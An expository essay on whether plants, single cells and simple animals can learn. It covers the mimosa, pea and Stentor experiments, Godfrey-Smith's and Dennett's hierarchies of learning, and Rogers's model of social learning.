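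Lincoln Taiz, a plant physiologist, has been one of the most persistent critics since then. Taiz and colleagues hold that electrical signals, hormones and inherited growth programmes explain what plants do without any need for thought. For example, when a caterpillar bites a leaf of *Arabidopsis*, a small weed that many plant scientists study, glutamate acts as a wound signal. Channels in the cells turn the signal into waves of calcium, which spread to distant parts of the plant and start its defences. According to the review of the debate, these steps are not really controversial, but people disagree about whether to call them information processing in the cognitive sense or sophisticated physiology.

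Human brains also work by signals, including glutamate, so calling all this "only signalling" doesn't show that plants lack intelligence. A better objection is that a plant is a Darwinian creature in Dennett's sense, and that the cleverness of a root that branches in rich soil lies in the natural selection that produced it. Trewavas's definition can't distinguish a plant that solves a problem itself from one that follows an inherited rule with many settings, because such a rule also produces adaptively variable behaviour within one lifetime. Cvrčková, Žárský and Markoš (2016), in *Plant Studies May Lead Us to Rethink the Concept of Behavior*, add that the definition requires a prior understanding of behaviour. If growth doesn't count as behaviour, most of Trewavas's examples no longer qualify.

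Learning matters so much in the dispute because a plant that can learn inherits that ability, but not what it learns during its own life. If plants can learn, the claim that they only carry out inherited rules is false.

### Mimosas that stopped folding

The sensitive plant, *Mimosa pudica*, folds its leaves when disturbed. This probably deters leaf-eaters, but it can cut photosynthesis by up to 40%. In *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower* (2014), Gagliano, Renton and colleagues dropped potted mimosas 15 centimetres down a rail onto a foam base, which made all the leaves close. They trained 56 plants, half in dim light and half in bright light, with several series of 60 drops in one day. Leaves began to reopen after the first four to six drops, and later in the day they stopped closing at all. The plants in dim light, which had less energy to spare, changed their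 response faster.

The plants might have stopped closing their leaves because they ran out of energy, or because whatever senses a jolt became less sensitive. To rule this out, Gagliano and colleagues shook each plant for five seconds. The leaves closed, so the plants weren't exhausted. Ten minutes later they ignored the drops again. The researchers called this result dishabituation, but that term normally means that the old stimulus regains its effect after a new one, which did not happen here. The plants responded differently to two kinds of disturbance, which fits learning but also fits a sensor that had become less sensitive to one kind of jolt.

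The most striking claim was that the plants remembered for 28 days. The team moved plants from dim to bright light or the reverse, left them alone for that time, then repeated the drops on 26 plants, including some controls. Measured only at the end of each series, the leaves of plants moved into bright light did no better in the first series after the break than in their very first series, so these plants may have quickly learned again rather than remembered. Plants moved into dim light did better than before, but dim light speeds up habituation anyway. Gagliano and colleagues reject this explanation because responses on the second training day were stronger and their variance was 63% to 85% lower. The untrained controls got only one drop each. Untrained plants of the same age given the full course of drops would have been a better comparison.

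In *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?* (2025), Vishton and Bartosh repeatedly gave mimosas two days with light followed by one without. Over about 15 days, the plants came to move more in the dark hours before a day that was likely to have light. An internal rhythm with a three-day period could explain this, so the researchers also changed the length of the days. They concluded that the plants were tracking the number of light events rather than elapsed time. This claim is surprising, and other laboratories need to test it.

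### Peas in a maze

Classical conditioning would be a bigger step than habituation, because the learner has to connect two events. In *Learning by Association in Plants*, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) put 45 pea seedlings in darkness, each inside a pipe that forked into two arms. Three times a day for three days, a small fan blew, followed by blue light, which peas naturally grow towards. Some seedlings always got the fan and the light from the same arm, and others from opposite arms, but the light moved from arm to arm between sessions. On the fourth day, as the seedlings reached the fork, 26 got only the fan, which the researchers placed so that it predicted light in the arm where light had not last appeared. The other 19 got neither fan nor light.

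All 19 undisturbed seedlings grew towards the last light. Of the 26 tested with the fan, 17 grew where it predicted light (8 of the 13 in the same-arm group and 9 of the 13 in the opposite-arm group). Chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in twelve. The experiment shows that the fan disturbed the peas' usual response, but it's less clear that they had learned what the fan meant, since a breeze that made them grow at random might well have given the same figures. In a second experiment with 83 seedlings, most of those trained during their daytime again grew towards the fan, but those trained partly or wholly in their night did not. This makes luck a less likely explanation.

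Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, called the alternative "fan-induced amnesia" and ran a larger version of the experiment, with 203 plants in the four main groups against 73 in the original. The person who scored the plants didn't know which treatment each had received. The fan made no significant difference. But Markel's undisturbed plants, unlike the original ones, had only a slight tendency to grow towards the last light. Markel also had to discard about 40% of the plants for growing too fast or too slowly.

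The original method needs plants that reliably follow the light, because otherwise nobody can tell when training has overridden that habit. Markel's plants didn't, so the failed replication is weak evidence that peas can't learn and better evidence that the method is fragile. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, called the protocol unsuitable for testing associative learning. Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, argued that differences in the set-up couldn't explain the failure. Markel had used a different variety of pea, because the original wasn't available, and fans with a listed speed of 10,000 revolutions per minute instead of 5,000. The journal's reviewers, whose letter accompanies *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, called the replication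 rigorous and said it raised major concerns about the original claim.

Older research doesn't settle whether plants can be conditioned. *Debunking a myth*, which Taiz co-wrote, cites a review of plant conditioning studies, mostly from the 1960s, that found mixed results and no replications of the positive ones. *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* (2025) reported that after one session of ultrasound combined with drought, ultrasound alone produced the same gene activity as drought. Showing that plants have learned such an association requires a comparison with plants that get both treatments at separate times, because stress can make an organism react more strongly to everything.

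Animals can fail conditioning tests too. Flatworms have brains, and claims to have conditioned them go back to the 1950s, but *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* (2026) reports no robust conditioning with old or new methods. A failure to condition peas therefore doesn't show that plants are a special case.

### Cells that ignore taps and bitter food

Evidence of learning is stronger for single cells than for plants. The slime mould *Physarum* is a single cell with many nuclei that can spread over several square metres. In 2016 Boisseau and colleagues made *Physarum* cross a bridge of jelly containing quinine, which repels it, to reach food. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of *Physarum* research, reports that the mould hesitated less and less over five days. Moulds that had got used to quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa,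 which rules out fatigue or a general loss of sensitivity. A trained mould also kept what it had learned after it fused with another of the same clone. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* (2023) reports a repeat of the procedure, with habituation after four days.

Part of this memory may be quinine itself, which the mould absorbs as it crosses. Earlier experiments suggest that keeping the chemical inside the cell matters for habituation. The 2023 study also found that the mould's network of tubes changed from a branching pattern to a mesh during training, and suggested that the network helps to store the memory. Either kind of storage is enough for individual learning, but anyone who thinks that memory must represent something will require more than storage.

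*Stentor coeruleus*, a trumpet-shaped, single-celled organism that lives in ponds, shrinks into a ball when jolted and stops doing so if the jolts continue. In a group of cells, this response appears to fade gradually, but Rajan, Makushok and colleagues (2023) found that each cell switches abruptly between a responsive and an unresponsive state.

A leaky bucket is a good model of the simplest kind of habituation. Each tap on the cell adds water, a fuller bucket makes the cell less likely to contract, and the water drains during a rest. *Stentor* habituates faster the second time, after a rest, but this could be because the bucket hadn't fully drained. The Harvard study *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* tested this by giving cells 60 taps, a rest of one to five hours and 60 more taps, with 100 cells in each of 12 combinations of timing. The researchers then compared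 how fast responses were falling at moments when the cells were equally likely to contract. With a single bucket, the speeds should match. They didn't, so the cell seems to have a second memory that works on a longer timescale. A reviewer who had suspected incomplete recovery found the new evidence strong.

UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) reports that *Stentor* uses molecular machinery like that of neurons. But *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (Rajan, Albright and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cells habituated faster when given drugs that block the making of new proteins, whereas such drugs tend to have the opposite effect in animals. Gadye, in *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery*, suggests that the cells learn by tagging proteins they already have.

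It is less certain whether single cells can be conditioned. In the 1950s Beatrice Gelber lowered a wire coated with bacteria, which *Paramecium* eat, among *Paramecium* cells, and the cells later gathered on the wire when it was clean. Critics thought leftover bacteria had attracted them. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (2021) argues that her work deserves another look. *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* (2019) reports that after an electric field was paired with a chemical that attracts *Amoeba proteus*, the amoebae moved in a new pattern in the field for 44 minutes on average.

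The newest claim of learning in a single cell concerns *Stentor*. Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* describes how the cognitive neuroscientist Samuel Gershman and his colleagues gave a few dozen cells a weak tap, then a strong one a second later, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. After about ten pairs the cells contracted more readily at the weak tap, though the effect later faded. This is conditioning in an organism without neurons if only the pairing produces the effect, but sensitization if strong taps alone also do.

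### The thermostat problem

A thermostat senses the temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off. Its behaviour varies within its lifetime to suit the conditions. If responsiveness is enough for intelligence, the thermostat seems to qualify. Some people accept this. The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in 1979 that thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and Levin puts them near the bottom of his continuum of minds. Anyone who doesn't accept it needs a further condition for intelligence, and most candidates either still include some thermostats or exclude some plants.

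| Condition | Plain thermostat | Thermostat that learns when people are home | Plants | *Stentor* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts to present conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acts in ways that help keep it alive | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Changes lastingly through its own experience | No | Yes | Probably, in *Mimosa* | Yes |
| Learns that one event predicts another | No | Yes | Unproven | Early evidence |
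| Has neurons | No | No | No | No |

Trewavas can make survival his condition for intelligence, since he defines adaptive behaviour as behaviour that helps a plant survive. This is the only condition in the table that includes all plants and excludes both thermostats, because nothing a thermostat does keeps it alive. But it also excludes a chess program, however well it plays, and includes nearly every living thing, so calling a plant intelligent would by itself tell people little about the plant that they didn't already know.

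A learning condition like Fridland's excludes a thermostat, which does not learn from experience. It also excludes most of Trewavas's examples, unless someone shows that a root branches differently because of what happened to it before. But the condition is easy to meet. *Engineering Basal Cognition* describes minimal genetic circuits for habituation and sensitization, so a few genes may be enough. An engineer could also make a doorbell habituate by adding a leaky bucket, a variable that rises with each press and decays over time.

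Complexity does not sharply separate organisms from control devices either. Plants combine light, gravity, touch, water and chemical signals. A simple thermostat has only one input, but the climate control of a large building may use hundreds of sensors. The bacterium's method of comparing present with past concentrations uses integral control, as do many industrial controllers. Requiring neurons excludes every thermostat, but it also rules out plants by definition, along with any intelligent machine. Another option is to accept that responsiveness comes in degrees, with a thermostat very low and a plant much higher. On that view, whether plants count as intelligent depends on what they are compared with.

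### What experiments could decide

Trewavas and Taiz could agree on every fact about how a root finds nitrate and still disagree about whether the root is intelligent. That part of their dispute is about what "intelligent" means, so further measurement of roots wouldn't settle it. The survey *Understanding interdisciplinary perspectives of plant intelligence* found the same split among its respondents. Some thought that learning, memory and association were forms of intelligence, while others thought that basic versions of them weren't enough.

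An experiment could settle whether peas can be conditioned. The two sides could agree beforehand on one variety of pea, one type of fan and one scoring rule, and first confirm that untrained plants grow toward the last light. They could then add a group that gets the fan and the light at unrelated times. If the fan steers trained plants but not this group, peas can learn associations. If it has the same effect on both, the plants in the 2016 study were probably responding to the wind itself. A similar control would settle most of the argument about *Stentor* and paired taps. Testing whether *Mimosa* remembers for a month requires a group of untrained plants of the same age, which has been missing so far.

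Some cases lie in between, because people have to agree on what a test measures before they can run it. Methods for testing animals assume that the subject moves at a certain speed and meets separate events, which may not be true of a cell in a pond. According to McGivernLab's *Events* page, which announces a November 2026 workshop in Edinburgh, it is unresolved whether such methods transfer directly to microbes. Inheritance is another complication, since bacteria store memories across generations, according to Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* (2026). When a bacterium divides and both halves behave differently because of what happened before the split, it isn't clear whether they learned from their own experience or inherited the result. More data on bacteria won't settle this until someone decides what counts as an individual.

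## Whether the forms of learning make a ladder or a tree

Experiments on peas and pond cells have not settled how far learning extends beyond animals. Animals certainly learn in several ways, so they are the best place to check whether each type of intelligence includes the one below it, which would put animals in order, or whether the types branch, which would leave some pairs of animals unranked.

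An evolutionary tree can contain a ladder if some abilities evolve only where others already exist. Penguins and puffins, for example, independently evolved the ability to swim with their wings, but both lineages already had wings. Godfrey-Smith looks for the same pattern in learning. Suppose an ability X appears early, and an ability Y appears later, perhaps several times, but only in branches that already have X. Every animal with Y then also has X, unless its ancestors lost it. An animal with Y whose ancestors never had X would break the pattern. This test is rather lenient, because anyone who finds an animal with Y but not X can suggest that its ancestors had X and lost it.

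### Learning what predicts what

Godfrey-Smith keeps Dennett's Darwinian creatures at the bottom and puts a new kind, Humean creatures, between them and the Skinnerian ones. He names them after the philosopher David Hume, who thought that ideas which occur together in the mind come to prompt each other. Humean creatures are capable of classical conditioning. Ivan Pavlov's dogs, for example, came to respond to a bell as they already responded to food, without trying things out and dropping whatever failed. So if Humean creatures came before Skinnerian ones, evolution's first step beyond inherited behaviour was learning by association, rather than the further round of generating and testing that Dennett's tower would lead one to expect.

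Godfrey-Smith uses a 2013 review by Clint Perry, Andrew Barron and Ken Cheng of the forms of learning that experimenters had found in invertebrates. The reviewers found classical conditioning almost everywhere among the bilaterians, the animals with a left and a right side, which include worms, insects, octopuses and humans. Even the nematode *C. elegans* can learn this way. Nobody had shown conditioning in millipedes, barnacles, sea squirts or rotifers (tiny water animals). Outside the bilaterians, the reviewers accepted only one report of it, in a sea anemone.

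Instrumental conditioning was much patchier across animal groups than classical conditioning. Bees, crabs, crickets and some molluscs could learn this way, but spiders, wasps and worms had shown only classical conditioning. Every animal that learned from reward could also learn by prediction, so Skinnerian creatures formed a subset of Humean ones. Godfrey-Smith infers from the patchiness that instrumental learning probably evolved several times, unless many lineages lost it or experimenters missed it.

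Experimenters can easily miss an ability by using a signal that the animal barely senses, and they may leave negative results unpublished because journals prefer positive ones. Perry and colleagues presented their chart as a list of abilities that experimenters had found, so a gap in it doesn't mean that the animal lacks the ability. Godfrey-Smith treats a gap as provisional evidence of absence when many people have studied the animal. That is reasonable for the nematode, which many laboratories study, but much less so for the rotifer.

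### Why learning from reward asks more of a nervous system

Godfrey-Smith also gives a reason to expect this order, based on how neurons connect. Suppose that neuron A responds to food, neuron B responds to a bell, and both connect to neuron C, which makes a dog salivate. At first only A can make C fire. If the bell and the food come together, B is active while A is making C fire. Under Hebb's rule ("neurons that fire together, wire together"), this strengthens the connection from B to C each time. If C needs an input of 1 to fire, B starts by supplying 0.2, and each meal with the bell adds 0.1, then after eight meals the bell alone makes the dog salivate. The only change is at one junction between two neurons, and nothing in the dog has to register whether the outcome was good.

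When a rat happens to press a lever and gets food, the same wiring could teach it that a press predicts food, but would give it no reason to press again. Unlike the bell, which rings whatever the dog does, the lever goes down only if the rat pushes it, so a rat that could only predict would have to wait until it next happened to press. To press more often *because* of the food, it needs some way to register a good result and feed that back into whatever produced the press.

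The comparison is between the simplest versions of the two forms, and many animals use a more demanding kind of classical conditioning. Balleine and colleagues gave rats a sweet drink flavoured with orange and lime, and later an unsweetened drink flavoured with lime alone. These rats then preferred orange more strongly than rats whose lime drink had been sweet, as if they had worked out that the orange must have been the source of the sugar. This sort of learning may well require more of a brain than simple learning from reward, so the order applies to when each form first appears and not to everything an animal later does with it.

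The biologist Björn Brembs thinks the distinction between Humean and Skinnerian learning needs rethinking. When a rat presses a lever more often after getting food, one can say that the food rewarded the press or that the feeling of pressing became a signal for food, as the bell did for Pavlov's dog. Godfrey-Smith answers by imagining an animal that cannot tell good outcomes from bad ones. It might still learn that one event follows another, and respond to the earlier event with a reaction it had inherited for the later one. Such an animal would be Humean without being Skinnerian, so the two abilities differ in principle. Brembs's point remains a problem in the laboratory, where an experimenter sees only the changed behaviour and has to infer which ability produced it.

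### Jellyfish and sea anemones

Jellyfish, sea anemones and the freshwater *Hydra* are cnidarians, whose lineage may have split from that of the bilaterians 650 or 700 million years ago. They have neurons but no central brain. A 2021 review, *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution*, found only one report of associative learning (classical or instrumental conditioning) in cnidarians, an old anemone study that later results had not replicated.

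Two years later, Botton-Amiot, Martínez Serra and Sprecher (2023), in *Associative learning in the cnidarian Nematostella vectensis*, reported success with another anemone. They paired a flash of light with an electric shock, which makes an anemone pull in its tentacles. After repeated training, 72% of these anemones pulled in their tentacles at the light alone, while animals in the control conditions did not form the association. Botton-Amiot and colleagues conclude that associative learning arose before nervous systems became centralized. That follows if anemones and bilaterians inherited the ability from a common ancestor, but Godfrey-Smith had already suggested that classical conditioning may be useful enough, and easy enough to build, to have evolved more than once. On either account the anemone is a Humean creature, and the result does not contradict the tower.

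The Caribbean box jellyfish, *Tripedalia cystophora*, is a harder case. It hunts among mangrove roots and uses its 24 eyes, set in four knobs called rhopalia, to avoid them. Jan Bielecki and colleagues put jellyfish in a round tank with grey and white stripes. The grey stripes resembled distant roots because their contrast was low, and at first the animals often bumped into the wall. Within a few minutes they kept farther away and hit it about half as often.

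The researchers then removed rhopalia from the animals and showed these isolated organs moving grey bars, paired with weak electric pulses that imitated a collision. According to Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain*, the rhopalia learned after five training sessions. When the bars and pulses were not paired, the rhopalia responded no more than usual.

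*Associative learning* (2023), a commentary on the study in Current Biology, calls the result operant conditioning, another name for instrumental conditioning, and says nobody had convincingly demonstrated it in a cnidarian before. If that is right, learning from consequences also occurs outside two-sided animals, and the pattern in the 2013 review was wrong on this point.

The jellyfish may only have learned to predict, however. The species already swerves away from roots, so a jellyfish might learn that a faint grey bar predicts a bump and then swerve at the bar, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated at the bell. The rhopalia experiment fits this explanation especially well, since an eye cluster in a dish cannot steer away from anything. A better test would pair a jellyfish whose bumps depended on its own swerves with a partner that got the same bumps at the same moments whatever it did. If both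 learned equally well, prediction would be enough to explain the result. If only the animal in control of its bumps learned, the case for instrumental conditioning would be strong.

The jellyfish study casts doubt on the claim about two-sided animals but doesn't yet overturn it. It weakens the evidence that prediction came first. It doesn't affect the nesting, which would fail only if some animal could learn from reward but not learn to predict. In Science News' *These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn*, Bielecki suggests that learning may be an integral part of nerve cells or of very limited circuits. Freethink's *Jellyfish surprise scientists by learning without a brain* quotes a bolder suggestion from the study, that operant conditioning may be "a fundamental property of all nervous systems". If so, both forms may be as old as neurons, though one species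 is weak evidence for that.

The two studies also show that the earlier lack of evidence meant little. *On being a Hydra with, and without, a nervous system*, a 2023 review, describes learning in cnidarians as understudied. In 1905 Wagner found that *Hydra* stopped contracting after frequent pokes, but the animals might have been tired. About fifty years later, Rushforth and colleagues ruled out fatigue by showing that animals that had stopped responding to pokes still contracted in response to light.

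### Where the paths divide

Beyond learning from reward, Godfrey-Smith thinks the tower probably breaks down. He describes five further kinds of creature:

- Carnapian creatures, named after the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, learn abstract relations such as "larger than".
- Pearlian creatures, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, understand causes well enough to intervene in them.
- Tolmanian creatures, named after the psychologist E. C. Tolman, navigate with inner maps.
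- Mimetic creatures copy others.
- Popperian creatures, which he takes over from Dennett, test possible actions in their heads.

Bees are the best-documented Carnapians among invertebrates. Avarguès-Weber and colleagues trained honeybees to choose the larger of two objects, then showed them a pair in new sizes. Suppose a bee was rewarded at a 3-centimetre disc beside a 2-centimetre one, and then saw discs of 3.5 and 5 centimetres. A bee that had memorized the rewarded size would choose the 3.5-centimetre disc, the closer match. In the actual test, which had the same structure, the bees chose the larger object. They had learned a relation through reward. A honeybee's brain has a volume of about one cubic millimetre.

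An animal might see the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. A Humean creature can learn to look for fruit when it's windy. A Skinnerian creature that happens to shake a branch and gets fruit can learn to do it again. A Pearlian creature can realize from watching the wind that it could shake the branch itself, even though it has never done so.

In 2014 Alex Taylor and colleagues used a puzzle box to test causal understanding in two-year-old children and New Caledonian crows, which are famous for making tools. During training, the subjects sometimes got a reward from the box in a way that should have revealed a new shortcut to anyone who understood what caused the reward. The children used the shortcut and the crows did not. The crows did repeat actions that had already brought a reward, so they seem to have treated the box as a problem in instrumental conditioning. Godfrey-Smith takes this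 to suggest that spotting patterns and understanding causes may be separate kinds of learning.

The crows look cleverer in a different test. In *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* (2018), eight birds were given pieces of material that were each too short to reach the food. Without training, four joined pieces to make a tool that was long enough, and one made tools from three and four pieces. Direct reinforcement cannot explain this, and the researchers suggest that the birds may have simulated the result mentally, which would make them Popperian. Godfrey-Smith suspects that testing actions in the head may require causal reasoning. If he is right, the crows probably have some causal understanding that the puzzle box failed to bring out. If they lack that understanding, as the puzzle box results suggested, then a creature can simulate outcomes without being Pearlian.

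The definition of a Popperian creature also matters. Dennett sometimes counts any animal that uses information from its surroundings to filter which new actions it tries, a standard that even fish meet. Godfrey-Smith objects that classical conditioning alone could supply such a filter, for instance when an animal stays away from a smell it associates with danger. He requires something inside the animal that assesses an action's consequences before the animal performs it. People can do this, and some mammals and birds may.

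Godfrey-Smith draws several paths leading out of the Skinnerian stage. An animal may take more than one, and paths that part can meet again, so the region beyond that stage is a network and not strictly a tree. Honeybees grasp abstract relations. They also seem to have maps, as Millikan also thought, since they get home even after experimenters have disrupted the simpler methods they might use. Octopuses wander in long loops and often return to their dens from a new direction, even through turbulent water, so they may have maps too.

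### Whether a network leaves any order

A network makes it possible that two animals cannot be ranked by their types of learning, but it doesn't guarantee it. Godfrey-Smith offers a tentative picture in which bees can copy, map and abstract but lack a rich notion of cause, octopuses can copy and map but may have little use for abstraction, and tortoises can copy but may do nothing else on the list. These three happen to form a line, because each set of types contains the one before it:

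{copy} ⊂ {copy, map} ⊂ {copy, map, abstract}

The tortoise ranks below the octopus, and the octopus ranks below the bee. Disproving this order would require two animals that each have an ability the other lacks, such as a grasp of relations in one and a mental map in the other.

To show that the later types of learning branch, researchers would need to find two animals that each lack a type the other has, and it is hard to show that an animal lacks an ability. It is easier to support the claim that the early types nest, because each animal that learns from reward and also passes a test of prediction counts in its favour. The evidence for nesting among the early types is therefore better than the evidence for branching among the later ones. Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that the branching would be hard to demonstrate decisively, and he allows that a single innovation might lie behind several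 of the later abilities.

Some animals are assumed to lack abilities that nobody has rigorously tested. Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *NSF Workshop Report*, mention the assumption that ferrets would struggle to recognize themselves in a mirror or to understand other ferrets' intentions. Even when animals fail a careful test, as the crows did, the result shows only that those birds did not use the shortcut with that box. In his answer to Clatterbuck, Dennett instead recommends starting from the assumption that an animal lacks human-level comprehension, because nature is full of creatures that do clever things without understanding them. That is a sound precaution when asking what a crow understands, but a poor guide to simpler abilities, as the anemones showed.

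Dennett replies to Godfrey-Smith in the book that contains the chapter on towers and trees. In his answer to Clatterbuck, from the same year, he maintains that learning must work by something like natural selection. Godfrey-Smith agrees that natural selection comes first, but argues that the Humean creatures it built pick up patterns without generating and testing anything.

Dennett defends his four creatures as deliberate simplifications. This answers the complaint that the types are too neat, but it is a weaker reply to the objection that the forms of learning branch. If they do branch, a single sequence will mislead readers about which forms can follow which.

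### Sorting nervous systems by structure

Barron and colleagues avoid much of this by ordering nervous systems instead of abilities. They see a dilemma in building a ladder from abilities such as planning or language. If an ability was useful when it appeared, ordinary natural selection explains it, and there is no need to call it a major transition. If it was useful only for what it later made possible, its origin is unexplained, because natural selection can't favour a trait for its future benefits. They add that scientists don't agree on which abilities are basic, and that lists of big steps tend to favour whatever makes humans special.

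Barron and colleagues instead ask how information moves through a nervous system. In a nematode it mostly runs one way, from the senses through the brain to the muscles. In a fly it loops back, so that later stages can influence earlier ones. A loop can keep a signal active after its cause has gone, which gives the insect a short-term memory and lets it connect events separated in time. Barron and colleagues think this wiring also makes it possible to learn simple abstract relations, which would help explain how bees learn them. Selection for efficiency or robustness could have produced the loops, and the new abilities could have followed as a side effect.

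The next structure is called laminated. Several looped systems work side by side on the same information and affect one another, as the cortex and cerebellum of a mammal do. The name refers to this organization, not to visible layers, so bird brains count as laminated even though their tissue forms clusters. Vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses have laminated brains. Human brains can also change their own flow of control to suit a task.

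These structures look more like a ladder than Godfrey-Smith's later creatures do, because each one largely keeps what came before and adds to it. But they are ordered by which abilities can evolve, not by which have evolved. The octopus ranks above the bee in this order, but below it if we count types of learning in Godfrey-Smith's tentative picture. Neither order is a mistake, because they rank different things.

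The structural view is also hard to test by experiments on learning. It allows simple associative learning in nervous systems with no centre, so learning in anemones fits the view, and learning in jellyfish would only extend the range. The recent attempts to condition flatworms, which have brains, failed, but this doesn't count against the view either, because a brain makes certain kinds of learning possible without guaranteeing them. Since the view is compatible with either result, it needs other support, such as models showing what a given wiring cannot compute. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* (2025) also starts from structure, and argues for extending the idea of major transitions to biological units at every level of organization.

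Some researchers would give up the search for a sequence of general abilities. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, see the old ladder of nature in words such as "higher" and "advanced", which biologists hardly ever apply to locomotion or metabolism. For example, people describe crows as feathered apes but never describe apes as wingless crows. Barton and Barrett argue that researchers cannot separate thinking from the senses and limbs it serves, and so should not expect to find the same ability in very different bodies. Their argument counts against Godfrey-Smith's network as well as Dennett's tower, since "maps" and "causes" are also general categories that people devised with human thought in mind.

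This goes too far if it means that a bee and a child cannot both learn "larger than", because experimenters can define that ability by what the learner does with a new pair of objects, whatever its eyes and brain are like. But the warning is well founded for degrees of ability. Leadbeater and Thornton describe research on *Heliconius* butterflies, which visit scattered plants for pollen and have unusually large mushroom bodies, the brain regions that store many of an insect's memories. They have better long-term visual memory than related butterflies but are no better at learning to associate smells. So even within associative learning, an animal can do better than its relatives with one sense but not with another.

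## What learning from others adds

In his tower, Dennett places Gregorian creatures, which think with tools and words that others have made, above creatures that test actions in their heads. Godfrey-Smith thinks simple copying doesn't belong so high, because an animal that copies a neighbour can use the results of the neighbour's trial and error without imagining any outcomes. He therefore gives mimetic creatures their own branch.

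Learning from others might be a separate type of intelligence rather than a higher one. It might also just be ordinary learning in which the information comes from another animal. The answer affects how intelligence is ranked and who deserves credit for a skill that someone else worked out.

### Why copying need not make anyone better off

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed that a population need not do better once some of its members can copy, as one would expect if copying were a higher type of intelligence. He imagined a species called the snerdwump, whose environment can be in either of two states, each suited to a different behaviour. The right behaviour earns a benefit *b*, and the wrong one loses the same amount. In each generation there is a chance *u* of a disturbance, after which both states are equally likely.

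Some snerdwumps are individual learners. They find out the state for themselves, so they always behave correctly, but finding out has a cost. Rogers writes the cost *c* as a share of the benefit *b*, so a learner's net benefit is *b*(1 − *c*), or 0.8 when *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.2. The others copy a random member of the previous generation, and in the simplest version copying has no cost.

A copier's information is current if nothing has disturbed the environment since the last generation and if the individual it copied had current information. Suppose a share *p* of the population copies. With chance 1 − *p* the copier has picked an individual learner, whose information was certainly current. With chance *p* it has picked another copier, whose information was current with the same chance *q* as its own. So:

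q = (1 − u) · [(1 − p) + p · q]

Solving for *q* gives:

q = (1 − u)(1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − u))

A copier with outdated information is as likely to be right as wrong, so it earns nothing on average. A copier's average payoff is therefore *q* times *b*, or just *q* when *b* is 1. If *u* is 0.1, the payoffs are:

| Share of copiers | Copier's payoff | Learner's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
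| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One third | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 56% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The first copiers get a higher payoff than the learners, so natural selection spreads copying. The average payoff is highest when about a third of the population copies, but copiers still do better than learners at that point, so copying keeps spreading. It settles at 56% of the population, where copiers and learners both get 0.8, the same payoff everyone got before anyone copied.

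The chance that a copier behaves correctly is higher than *q*, the chance that its information is up to date. When copying settles, *q* is 0.8, but half of the copiers with outdated information are right by luck, so 90% of copiers behave correctly.

Since most people agree that culture has helped humans, Rogers asked what his model left out. He pointed out that snerdwumps don't prefer to copy the successful, favour useful behaviours, improve on what they copy, or consider how good the available information is before deciding whether to copy. In the model, copying only replaces individual learning. To raise average fitness, copying has to make individual learning easier or more effective.

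Suppose every snerdwump copies first, checks whether the behaviour works, and learns for itself only if it doesn't, a strategy called critical social learning. Everyone then ends up behaving correctly, so the next generation copies behaviour that is wrong only if the environment has switched. That happens in 5% of generations, because half of all disturbances leave the state unchanged. If checking lowers the payoff by 0.05, the average payoff is 1 − 0.05 − (0.05 × 0.2) = 0.94, well above 0.8. In models where animals are spread over space, however, pure copying can spread even while it pulls the average below what individual learners would get.

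A creature that learned only by copying others would also break the nesting of types. Rogers's model shows that such a creature could prosper among individual learners, but it doesn't show that any exist.

### Ordinary learning with another animal as the source

There may be no pure copiers, because copying may depend on the same machinery as individual learning. In *What's Social About Social Learning?*, the psychologist Heyes argues that animals store what they learn from others through associative learning, which forms links between events, just as they do when they learn alone. She compares the senses, attention and motivation, which take in information, to the hands and teeth that take in food, and associative learning to the gut that digests it. She thinks only the intake is ever specially adapted for learning from others.

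Part of her evidence is that social learning comes in the same basic forms as individual learning. A monkey that sees another monkey handle one object in a pile is more likely to touch that object, a change caused by a single event, as in habituation. A monkey that sees another monkey act frightened near a snake avoids snakes afterwards. This is classical conditioning, with the other monkey's fear in place of a shock. A guest who sees the host close a cupboard with one foot and does the same has learned what an action achieves, as in instrumental conditioning.

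Rats come to prefer foods that they have smelled on another rat's breath. If this is associative learning, it should show blocking, in which an animal learns little about a new signal that arrives together with one it already knows. Researchers let rats meet a companion that had eaten marjoram, and later exposed them to marjoram and cinnamon together. One earlier meeting made no difference, but after five the rats learned less about the cinnamon.

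Heyes also reports that species and individuals that are good at learning from others tend to be good at learning alone. In a survey of 62 primate species, those that often learned from others also tended to find new solutions by themselves. Pigeons that quickly learned a trick by watching were also quick to get into a seed box alone, even after the researchers controlled for sex, rank and fear of new things. We would expect these results if a single mechanism underlies both kinds of learning.

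Animals that live mostly alone are another test, since evolution would have had little reason to give them a special ability to learn from others. In one experiment, red-footed tortoises, which are solitary, had to walk around a fence to reach food. None of the four that tried by themselves succeeded. Four others first watched a trained tortoise do it, then made the detour too, and they tended to turn the same way it had. According to *Cold-blooded culture?*, a review of learning in reptiles, the watchers had learned something general about the task and not just one route, but the mechanism is still unclear.

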